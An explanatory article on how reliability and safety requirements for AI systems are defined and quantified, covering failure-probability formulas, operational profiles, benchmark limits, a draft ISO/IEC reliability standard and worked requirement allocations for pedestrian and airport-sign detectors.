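# Reliability and safety requirements for AI systems: how they are defined, set and measured

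## What do reliability and safety mean for a system?

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Safety means that the system does not injure people or damage their surroundings, whether it works as intended or fails. Engineers developed these ideas, and ways to measure them, for aircraft, power stations and telephone networks, and later for the software that ran these systems.

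Reliability and safety now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories; language models, which produce text; AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps; and self-driving cars. Each of these has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour its developers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules.

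### The definition of reliability

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of "failure-free software operation" over a given period in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models with few changes. To estimate this probability, evaluators must first decide what counts as a failure, how long the period is and what the environment contains.

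A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its task requires. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures from the faults and errors that lead to them. A fault is an underlying defect, such as a wrong line of code. When a fault becomes active, it puts the system into a wrong internal state, called an error. An error leads to a failure only if it makes the system deliver the wrong service to the user. Many errors never do, and a fault can lie dormant for years. The paper's definition of failure also covers a system that meets its specification when the specification was inadequate. Language models have no such specification, which makes it hard to agree on what a failure is.

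The period can be a length of time or a number of demands. A demand is an occasion that requires the system to act, such as a request, a task or an obstacle to detect. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count tasks, each of which may take several prompts. They avoid counting single prompts because each prompt in a conversation depends on the ones before it.

An operational profile describes a system's environment as the probability distribution of the inputs or tasks it receives in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed drawing one up systematically and using it to guide development and testing. Suppose a language model fails on 1 in 1,000 summaries and 1 in 50 coding tasks. An editor who uses it for nine summaries to every coding task sees failures on 0.29% of tasks, while a programmer with the opposite mix sees them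 on 1.81%. Over 50 tasks, the editor has an 86% chance of seeing no failures and the programmer has a 40% chance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. They add that engineers could not test a program in one environment and then predict its reliability in another.

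### Why software fails at random

It seems natural to speak of the probability that hardware fails, because bolts fatigue and circuits corrode. Software does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concede that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, because the faults are there from the first day and the program is either correct or incorrect.

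Their answer is that the program receives inputs from the world at random. Some inputs trigger a fault, but most do not. Nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger one, since a known fault would be fixed, or when such an input will next arrive. Engineers call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from random hardware breakdowns, but Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds the label misleading. The label describes the fault, which causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. The sequence of failures a user experiences is still uncertain, and Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, conclude that only probabilities can describe it. Language models usually add randomness of their own, since they pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly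 the next time.

Faults also differ in how often inputs trigger them. Littlewood reproduces data from a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. The published rates for the first product in that data imply that the least active class, with 34% of the faults, accounts for less than 1% of the expected failures, while the most active class, with 0.7% of the faults, accounts for about 42%. A count of faults, or of faults removed, is therefore a poor guide to reliability.

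### The basic formulas

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one demand from its real use. If p stays the same and each demand is independent of the others, the probability of getting through n demands without failure is

(1 − p)^n

and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, which many people would call good, a run of 100 demands succeeds throughout only 37% of the time. With p = 0.001 it does so 90% of the time.

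For a system that runs continuously, the corresponding quantity is the failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation. If λ is constant, the probability of surviving for a time t is

e^(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. The mean is easy to misread as a guaranteed lifespan. The chance of surviving as long as the mean time to failure is e^(−1), or about 37%.

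Tests often yield failures per input while requirements speak of hours, so engineers need to convert. Butler and Finelli do it by letting K be the number of inputs per unit of time. In time t the system handles n = Kt inputs, and its probability of failing at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small and n is large, this is very nearly

1 − e^(−Ktp)

which means that the failure rate λ equals Kp.

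An assistant that handles 20 requests an hour and fails on 1 in 1,000 has a failure rate of 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 an hour and a mean time to failure of 50 hours. The probability that it fails at least once is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%, over an eight-hour day, and 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, over five such days.

Butler and Finelli start with a required failure probability for a flight-control computer, one in a billion over a 10-hour mission, and calculate the failure probability allowed per input. At 10 inputs a second, the computer handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so its probability of failing on each one can be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, which suggests that a test of practical length could establish little about its reliability.

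All of this assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend the assumption for a language model that starts each task in a fresh chat with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude agents and long conversations, where one step affects the next. When failures are not independent, the error can be large. For example, if 1% of 100-task sessions go wrong at every task and the rest never fail, the average failure probability per task is 1%. The formula then predicts that 37% of sessions will be free of failure, when 99% actually are.

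### Constant, rising and falling hazard rates

The formula e^(−λt) assumes that a system that has run for a year is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. A more general formula uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, and may change with time. (This statistical term is unrelated to a "hazard" in safety engineering.) If H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t, the probability of surviving to t is e^(−H(t)), according to *Hazard Function*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. When the hazard rate is constant, H(t) equals λt and the two formulas are the same.

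Engineers most often use the Weibull distribution to describe hazard rates that change over time, as IEEE's *Failure Rate* explains. It gives the probability of surviving to time t as e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is the shape. The hazard rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. The shape matters when extrapolating to longer times. Suppose three machines each have a 50% chance of surviving their first 100 hours. The chance of reaching 200 hours is 25% if the hazard rate is constant, 38% if it falls (k = 0.5) and 6% if it rises (k = 2).

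Many hardware products go through all three patterns. Defective units fail early, the rest fail at a low, steady rate for a long time, and then the rate rises as parts wear out. Plotted over time, the failure rate forms a "bathtub curve". *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab, gives errors in a new software release as an example of a falling rate.

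The failure rate falls because programmers repair faults. The faults that inputs trigger most often tend to appear first, so programmers fix those first, and each later fix removes a smaller share of the failures. Littlewood shows this effect in test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 seconds in total, and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold. A bad fix can also add a new fault and raise the failure rate.

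If a program and its use stay the same, there is no reason to expect its hazard rate to fall. The rate can rise if the world changes around the program. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, treats this as the AI equivalent of wearing out, in which performance degrades as new data drift away from the training data.

### Four ways to state a requirement

Engineers use "dependability" to cover reliability, safety, availability and related properties. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini list four common ways to express a dependability requirement as a number, each suited to a different kind of system.

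| Measure | What it gives | A system it suits | A figure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Expected failures per hour or other unit of operation | One that continuously controls a dangerous process | Airliner flight control: 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour |
| Probability of failure on demand | Chance of failing on one demand | One that acts only when another system gets into danger | Shutdown software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station: 10⁻³ |
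| Probability of surviving a mission | Chance of no failure from start to finish | One with a natural mission length, such as a flight | Life-critical systems: a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over 1 to 10 hours |
| Availability | Share of time the system is ready for use | A service whose losses grow with time out of action, such as airline reservations | A US air traffic control system: at most 3 seconds of downtime a year |

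The Sizewell figure comes from Littlewood and the mission figures from Butler and Finelli. The reactor and airliner requirements have different units, so the millionfold difference between the numbers doesn't mean the reactor requirement is a million times laxer. A protection system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand would fail about once in 1,000 years if it faced one demand a year, but about every 17 hours if it faced one every minute.

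A poorly chosen measure can also hide important differences. A computer that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair is available 99.9% of the time, and so is one that fails every 10 hours and recovers in 36 seconds. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini think rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, so they would limit the number of incidents as well as the total downtime. For flight control, they suggest measuring the failure rate per flight rather than per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and a long cruise adds hours without adding much danger.

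Requiring an extremely low failure rate can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, used on 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. An airliner has many critical systems, and each adds to the total risk.

### How safety differs from reliability

In safety engineering, harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian its software has not detected. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. A safety requirement is a testable condition that a system or component must meet to keep risk at or below a tolerable level.

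A system's reliability depends on how often it fails, whatever the consequences, while its safety depends on the harm it can cause. Two imaginary driverless shuttle buses, with invented figures, illustrate the difference. The first stops for no good reason about once every 10 hours and waits for a technician. It gets through an eight-hour day without failure only 45% of the time, so it is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt as long as it stops somewhere safe. The second averages 10,000 hours between failures and completes 99.9% of its days without one, but each time it fails, it kills a pedestrian it did not detect. An operator who ranked the two by reliability would buy the second, even though a hundred such shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would kill about 30 people a year.

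The first shuttle is safe only because a shuttle is usually safe once it has stopped. An airliner cannot pull over in mid-flight, so a loss of flight control is itself a hazard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that reliability and safety require the same statistics when every failure would be catastrophic.

A system can also do harm without malfunctioning. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course, defines reliability as conformance to a specification, and safety as causing no damage whether or not the system conforms. A shuttle whose designers never thought about floods may drive into deep water as specified. It is reliable but unsafe by the course's definitions. Under the broader definition from Avižienis and colleagues, the same event is a failure, because the specification did not describe what the shuttle was for. People who disagree about whether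 reliability is enough for safety are sometimes disagreeing only about which definition to use. Under either definition, a team that checks a system only against its specification will miss the hazards that the specification left out.

### Accuracy, robustness and security

Accuracy, the usual score in machine learning, is the proportion of correct outputs on a fixed set of examples. It equals 1 − p only if those examples represent real use. Even then, it describes performance on a single demand. A classifier with 95% accuracy has only a 36% chance of handling 20 independent demands without error.

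Robustness is the ability to keep working on inputs that are unusual or that someone has altered. In work on language models, it often means resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Reliability weights each input by how often it occurs, so a model can score well on reliability and still fail on inputs its users almost never send.

Security is protection against deliberate attack, which Avižienis and colleagues divide into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formulas above are of little use for security because they treat inputs as random draws from the operational profile. An attacker chooses the input, so after finding a fault that ordinary use would reach once in 5,000 years, they can trigger it at will.

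## What counts as correct operation when the system has learned its behaviour?

Before building a pump controller, engineers can usually decide what counts as a failure, over what period and in what environment. Each of these decisions is harder for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

### Deciding what a failure is

Programmers write conventional software to a specification, and testers check the program against it. Developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a specification. Nobody can list rules that pick out every pedestrian in every photograph, so developers collect photographs, have people label them and fit a model to the examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, attributes a conventional algorithm's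 behaviour to its instructions and a learned component's behaviour to its data.

The examples then stand in for the specification, but they give the right answer only for the inputs they contain. They may leave unclear whether a person on a poster or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. In the reference entry *Reliability*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that without a clear specification, some methods from software reliability do not carry over directly to AI.

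A learned component can also fail when its code contains no mistake. Delseny and colleagues describe three reasons. Approximation error occurs when the type of model cannot represent the ideal relation between inputs and outputs. Estimation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. Optimisation error occurs when the training algorithm settles on a model that is not the best one the data allow. ("Error" here means distance from the ideal, not a wrong internal state as in the previous section.) Engineers should therefore expect some failures even from a component whose developers did everything properly, and they may find no faulty line of code to repair.

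The labels can be wrong too. Suppose a detector fails on 10 of 10,000 test images, and the labellers mislabelled 50 others. The detector disagrees with the labels on 60 images, so its measured failure probability is 0.6%, six times the true figure. Rechecking those 60 images would correct the estimate, but it would not uncover images where the label and the detector are wrong in the same way, which can easily happen if the same people labelled the training data.

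Reliability formulas count each output as either a success or a failure, but many outputs are only partly right. A summary can have nine accurate sentences and one false one. Suppose that, of 1,000 summaries, 20 get the main point wrong and another 80 contain a minor error. The failure probability is 2% if evaluators tolerate minor errors and 10% if they don't. The appropriate standard depends on the use, because a wrong date may be harmless in a casual summary but cause serious problems in a court filing.

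Developers of self-driving cars often avoid defining correct operation by counting an event that is easy to record. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disengagement, when the automated system stops driving and the test driver takes over. The number of disengagements depends partly on the driver. A nervous driver takes over in situations the car would have handled, and an inattentive one may miss a real failure.

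### Choosing a unit of exposure

A failure rate has to be expressed per unit of time or use. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring failures per call for an algorithm and per mile for a self-driving car, and they think cycles of use often suit AI systems better than calendar time. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues add conversation length as a measure for chatbots.

A small unit gives evaluators more data, but it may not correspond to anything a user cares about. For a car's emergency braking, an encounter with an obstacle is a better unit than a video frame. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prefer the task to the single prompt, but even a task can be too small. They note that when software has memory, an "input" may have to mean everything since the last restart.

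### Why a detector's error rate is not the car's failure rate

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector processes 10 video frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them. In an hour it processes 36,000 frames and gets about 36 wrong, or one every 100 seconds on average. This does not mean that the car fails 36 times an hour.

Missing a pedestrian in a single frame may do no harm. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, and its software can fill in the gap if it detects the pedestrian in the frames before and after. Some errors involve things that do not affect the car's path, such as a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement.

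Errors also cluster in time. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever made the system miss the pedestrian in one frame, such as glare or an unusual posture, will probably do so in the next. The 36 wrong frames could be isolated errors, or they could be consecutive, in which case the system misses the pedestrian for 3.6 seconds while the car travels 50 metres.

Two detectors with the same accuracy per frame can differ greatly in safety if the errors of one cluster more. Suppose each is right on 99.9% of frames, and the car is in danger only if its detector misses a pedestrian for 10 frames in a row. If errors were independent, a run that long would begin about 3.6 × 10⁻²⁶ times an hour, which is effectively never. If instead each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in about 3.6 runs an hour, and 39% of those runs last at least 10 frames.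 That is about 1.4 dangerous runs an hour if a pedestrian is in the way each time.

The figure of 36 is not an upper limit on the car's failures either. The car can fail because of its brakes or route planning even when every frame is correct, and a false detection of a pedestrian can cause sudden braking. To connect the detector to the car's safety, engineers could instead measure how often it fails to detect a pedestrian in time for the car to stop, which cannot be derived from the 99.9% figure. If pedestrians step into the car's path twice an hour and the detector is too late for 1 in 100,000 of them, this failure happens 0.00002 times an hour, or once every 50,000 hours.

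### An environment nobody fully knows

Developers can rarely be sure of a product's operational profile. Before launch, they can only guess who will use the product and for what, but afterwards they can look at usage records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on how different groups use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data of this kind. Such records can show, for example, how often people ask for help with code, but a reliability estimate also depends on how difficult the requests in each category are.

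Hong and colleagues define a learned component's environment partly by its training dataset. They reason that the system may not recognise an object missing from the dataset, so the object is outside the intended operating environment. This reasoning helps identify where failures are likely, but it is a poor basis for measuring reliability. A developer who forgot to include wheelchair users in the training data could exclude every failure to detect them, even though they would still be on the road. It makes more sense to define the environment by where people will use the system, and to count a gap in the training data as a cause of failure.

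The difference between training and use is called distribution shift, and Hong and colleagues attribute many prediction errors to it. One of their examples is a study of how well models read brain scans that differ from those they trained on. A hospital can cause such a shift by buying a new scanner, without changing the model.

### Why accuracy on a dataset is not reliability

A model that answers 990 of 1,000 test questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 99% on that test. Evaluators have to infer its reliability, because reliability concerns tasks the model has not yet received. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are useful for comparing models, but they object to treating scores as measures of reliability when the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the user's. Scores can also rise because later models train on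 data similar to the test questions.

The editor and the programmer from the previous section show how much the mix of tasks matters. They both used model A, which failed on 0.1% of summaries and 2% of coding tasks. A hypothetical model B fails on 0.5% of summaries and 1% of coding tasks.

| Mix of tasks | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: half summaries, half coding | 1.05% | 0.75% |
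| Editor: nine summaries to one coding task | 0.29% | 0.55% |
| Programmer: one summary to nine coding tasks | 1.81% | 0.95% |

Model B scores better on the benchmark and is the better choice for the programmer, but the editor would see almost twice as many failures with it as with model A. The benchmark figure for model A is also a poor forecast for either of them. It implies a 59% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure, but the editor's chance is 86% and the programmer's is 40%. Both use the model in ordinary ways, but the benchmark assumes an equal mix of their two kinds of task.

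### What "over time" means

The period in a reliability claim is only a length of time when a fixed machine runs in a steady environment, but a learned component and the world around it may both change during that period.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish offline learning, in which the component learns from a frozen dataset, from online learning, in which it keeps learning from data it receives in use. They restrict their analysis to components that finish learning before they enter service. Such a component stays the same unless someone replaces it, so only its surroundings can change its failure probability. With online learning, the component in use differs somewhat from the one engineers tested.

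Even a frozen component can become less reliable. For example, a model that answers questions about tax rules may fail more often as the government revises those rules during the year. If its failure probability per question rises from 0.1% at launch to 0.3% twelve months later, someone who asks 100 questions a month will see their chance of a month without failure fall from about 90% to about 74%. A reliability figure for this model therefore needs to state the date it applies to as well as the length of time it covers.

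Replacing a model with a better version can also stop an application from working. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* (2024), an early outline of a proposed standard on AI reliability, describes an application that sends requests to a company's language model over the internet and always uses the latest version. Newer versions perform better at the application's task, but some also change the format of the output, and the application can't use it until its developers rewrite the prompts. The outline treats this change as a matter of quality or adaptability for the language model, but as a reliability failure for the application. A later version of the outline makes the same argument using a forecasting model instead of a language model.

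Failures caused by model updates do not depend on the number of requests. If the provider releases six updates a year and each has a 5% chance of breaking the application, the chance that at least one will break it within a year is 26%, however rarely the model fails on an ordinary request. The drafters suggest estimating the frequency of updates statistically, but concede that updates come at irregular intervals and that users do not know about them in advance. Developers can avoid the problem for a while by staying with one version, if the provider allows it. When they switch, test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

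According to Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, researchers have published more than 200 software reliability models since the early 1970s. No single curve fits every AI system. ISO/IEC's outline cites Jie Min and colleagues' study of disengagements by self-driving cars from four companies. One type of curve fitted the data for Waymo and Cruise, a second fitted Pony AI and a third fitted Zoox. The drafters suggest that sample size, driving speed, type of road or the nature of the failures could explain the differences. A curve that fits one company's past data could therefore predict another company's disengagements poorly.

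### How recent texts define AI reliability

Hong and colleagues keep the traditional definition but emphasise time, requiring the system to perform its function for the intended period. This suits a car or a robot that operates continuously, and it lets engineers use existing methods for failure rates. It fits a language model that sits idle between requests less well, unless the evaluator counts calls instead of hours. The evaluator must also decide what a failure is, and Hong and colleagues found many measures for individual algorithms but no universal one.

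Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability over future tasks instead of time. Unlike accuracy, their definition accounts for how reliability depends on the user, and their hierarchical statistical model estimates it separately for different kinds of task. The approach does not cover AI agents, requires a known operational profile, and gives a harmless failure the same weight as a disastrous one.

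Other definitions put consistency first. The international terminology standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Consistency matters for language models, whose answers vary partly at random, but the definition names no period or environment, so it is not enough on its own to put a number on reliability. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues describe a reliable system as one that behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated. This description does not deal with cases where the designers intended the wrong thing, as with the shuttle bus whose designers forgot about floods.

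Reliability can also be defined as a profile of several properties. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, divides it into maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness, and researchers have proposed a profile of twelve metrics for AI agents. A profile can show differences that a single probability does not. For example, two assistants may crash equally often, but one resumes where it stopped while the other loses an hour's work. But a buyer cannot tell from a profile how likely a system is to get through a day without failure, or whether better recovery makes up for more frequent crashes.

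### The draft standard on reliability assessment

India has proposed an international standard for measuring the reliability of AI systems to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The work is taking place in that committee, although the proposal is sometimes described as an Indian draft standard. The agenda in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) lists it among India's proposals to the joint committee. The Bureau's *Program of Work* (2026), dated 25 May 2026, lists no separate Indian draft on the subject.

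The formal proposal is ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024). National members voted on it between October 2024 and January 2025. DIN, the German standards body, lists 12 February 2025 as the start of work in its project record, *Information Technology*. The project, numbered ISO/IEC TS 25570, is still a working draft, and the 2026 project record from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists 27 May 2026 as the start of the working-draft study. The committee has not yet agreed on a text that anyone could comply with. It intends to produce a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard.

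The proposal keeps the traditional definition of reliability. ISO/IEC state that the assessment does not determine whether an output is "factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust". There is good reason to keep these questions apart, because a system that screens loan applications could meet its specification for a year and still treat some applicants unfairly, which a reliability figure would not measure.

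Reliability and safety still overlap in practice. Hong and colleagues looked at 126 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, and judged that 72 were related to reliability. Of those, 29 involved deaths or injuries. The true share of failures that cause injury is probably far lower, because journalists are more likely to report a failure that hurts someone.

Correctness is harder to separate from reliability, because a wrong answer is a failure for a system whose job is to give correct answers. The proposal itself cites a passage in ISO/IEC 22989 that describes a reliable AI system as one that provides the required predictions and decisions "consistently correctly". The 2024 outline also gives an example in which an AI agent that schedules meetings misidentifies the participants and proposes overlapping appointments, and it calls this a reliability failure. Similarly,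 the proposal excludes robustness from the assessment even though ISO/IEC 25059 counts it as part of reliability.

Another example in the outline is difficult to interpret. It describes a rule engine in a banking product that had passed extensive tests but had a 10⁻⁸ probability of running for an hour without failure. At a constant failure rate, that would mean about 18 failures an hour, which the tests should have revealed. If 10⁻⁸ was meant to be the probability of failure, the engine would already have far exceeded the outline's target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure. The outline has separate headings for machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning, but no text under them.

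The exclusions make the most sense if the people who set the requirement decide what counts as a failure, and the reliability assessor then estimates how often failures occur. On that reading, a wrong appointment counts as a failure because someone required correct appointments. The assessor can apply familiar statistics to the record of failures, but the proposal includes no method for deciding which outputs of a learned component are failures.

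## How is a tolerable level of harm turned into a requirement on a learned component?

Safety engineers start with the harm people could suffer and work down to the component, deciding which failures matter and how often they may happen. The same steps apply to a learned component, but the later ones are harder.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers designing a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians begin by listing hazards, such as approaching a pedestrian without braking, or braking hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there. They rate each hazard by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, then choose a tolerable frequency for it. They set lower frequencies for more severe harms, a principle the International Federation of Airworthiness calls proportionality. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a railway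 signal. A wrong "stop" might be tolerable once every 10,000 hours because it only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours because it could kill people.

The engineers then trace which component failures could lead to each hazard. They often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the hazard and branches down through the combinations of failures that would cause it. The car might not brake because the detector missed the pedestrian, because the planning software ignored the detection or because the brakes failed. Any one of these failures is enough to cause the hazard, so their frequencies add up, and the engineers divide the tolerable frequency among them. If the tolerable frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the engineers could give each of the three failures 10⁻⁷ per hour. They may instead give a larger share to the component that is hardest to improve.

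The last step is to write a testable condition. The National Research Council recommends stating the property the system must have, how much people will depend on it, and what the engineers assume about its surroundings. For the detector, the requirement might read: "When a pedestrian is in the car's path, the detector shall detect them in time for the car to stop, failing in no more than 1 in 1,000,000 such encounters. This requirement assumes daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h, and no more than 10 encounters an hour."

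The assumptions behind a requirement matter as much as the number in it. In another of the council's examples, the designers of a factory's protection system expect no more than 10 demands a year, but the factory needs it far more often. The system therefore also fails more often, even though it still meets its limit of one failure per 1,000 demands. The council advises taking such a system out of service, or protecting the factory in some other way, until engineers have re-examined the case for it.

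Engineers can also specify the wrong property. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and skimmed the wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. It ran off the end and hit an embankment. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression, as its specification required. The real requirement was to block reverse thrust only in the air, but the designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground always compresses its landing gear.

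Some requirements can be stated without a probability. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, propose working backwards through the control software to find which descriptions of the scene would let it keep the car safe. If the software can always stop the car in time when a pedestrian's reported position is within a metre of the true one, the detector must report positions to within a metre. A learned detector will sometimes break this condition, so engineers still have to decide how often it may do so.

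### Where one in a billion comes from

Civil aviation has the best-known very small target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, older European guidance on certifying airliners, explains how regulators arrived at it. They decided that an aircraft's systems should cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours in total, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. Engineers could not check that total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that would each prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each failure.

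European rules call a failure this rare "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of one type (as reproduced by Sassofia, a training company, 2024). This fits Littlewood and Strigini's calculation that 1,000 aircraft would have a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. At 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, that chance implies about 100 million flight hours. If each aircraft had 100 such possible failures, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes in the same fleet would be 10.

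Littlewood and Strigini note that the target excludes software faults. Aviation guidelines deliberately give software no failure probability, according to Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). They instead require developers to follow a stricter process when a failure would do more harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the same division in safety engineering generally, where engineers measure random hardware failures but rely on rigorous methods for software.

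Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a strict process and a numerical target for learned components. A good reason to add the target is that a strict process helps remove programming mistakes, but a learned component can fail even when its code has none.

### A worked allocation for a detector

Let T be the tolerable number of collisions an hour, D the number of demands an hour and c the share of the detector's misses that other protections stop. A demand here is an obstacle that the car will hit unless it brakes. If every remaining miss causes a collision, the detector's probability of failure on demand, p, must satisfy

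D × p × (1 − c) ≤ T, or p ≤ T / (D × (1 − c))

As an illustration, suppose collisions must stay below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the car meets 10 such obstacles an hour, and other protections, such as a separate radar, prevent a collision in 99% of the cases where the detector misses an obstacle. Then the detector's failure probability p can be no more than 10⁻⁷ / (10 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands. For a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, the collision limit would allow 40 collisions a year.

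Changing one assumption at a time gives different requirements for the same detector:

| Assumption changed | The detector may fail on |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million demands |
| 1 demand an hour | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60 demands an hour | 1 in 6 million |
| Other protections stop 99.9% of misses | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other protections stop 90% of misses | 1 in 10 million |
| No other protections | 1 in 100 million |
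| Other components use up 90% of the collision allowance | 1 in 10 million |

With 1 demand an hour and protections that stop 99.9% of misses, the detector may fail on 1 in 10,000 demands. With 60 demands an hour and protections that stop 90% of misses, it may fail on only 1 in 60 million. The second requirement is 6,000 times stricter, although the tolerable number of collisions is the same.

The least certain figure is often the share of the detector's misses that other protections stop. It has to reflect how those protections perform when the detector has missed something, which may be when conditions are worst for them too. Suppose half of the detector's misses happen in fog, and the other protections stop only 80% of the misses in fog but 99% of the rest. About 10.5% of misses then get through instead of 1%, and the detector's allowance shrinks to about 1 in 10 million.

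Engineers can also start from the component's error rate and calculate how much protection the rest of the system must provide. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles could meet the collision limit only if other protections stopped 99.999% of its misses. According to Delseny and colleagues, what engineers should do depends on how the model's error rate compares with the tolerable risk. If the error rate is far higher, stricter programming standards for the model will not help, and engineers need an independent protection elsewhere in the system. If it is far lower, ordinary engineering mistakes are the main concern. If the two are similar, engineers have to control both model errors and engineering mistakes.

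### An example from aviation

Pai carries out the whole derivation for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign at an airport. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. The example builds on an earlier safety assessment of the same system by other researchers.

The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so the assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure, tolerable once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree then gives the sign detector an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He states this as a limit per flight, but the halving effectively makes it a limit per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

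The next step is to turn this into a requirement for single images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. At that speed it covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves a little over a second for detection, and the system bases its decision on 12 images. It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, and fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.

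If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the other images, the probability of missing it in at least 7 of 12 is

Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and sets the requirement at 0.1. The network must therefore detect the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one. At exactly 90%, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, a quarter of the allowance.

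A 90% detection rate is enough here because the network gets 12 chances to detect a sign and needs only 6 successes. The number of successes required is a design choice. If the system needed 7 detections to confirm a sign, the network could miss only about 9% of images, while with 5 it could miss about 18%. Requiring fewer detections would also make false alarms more likely. Pai leaves out false alarms and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

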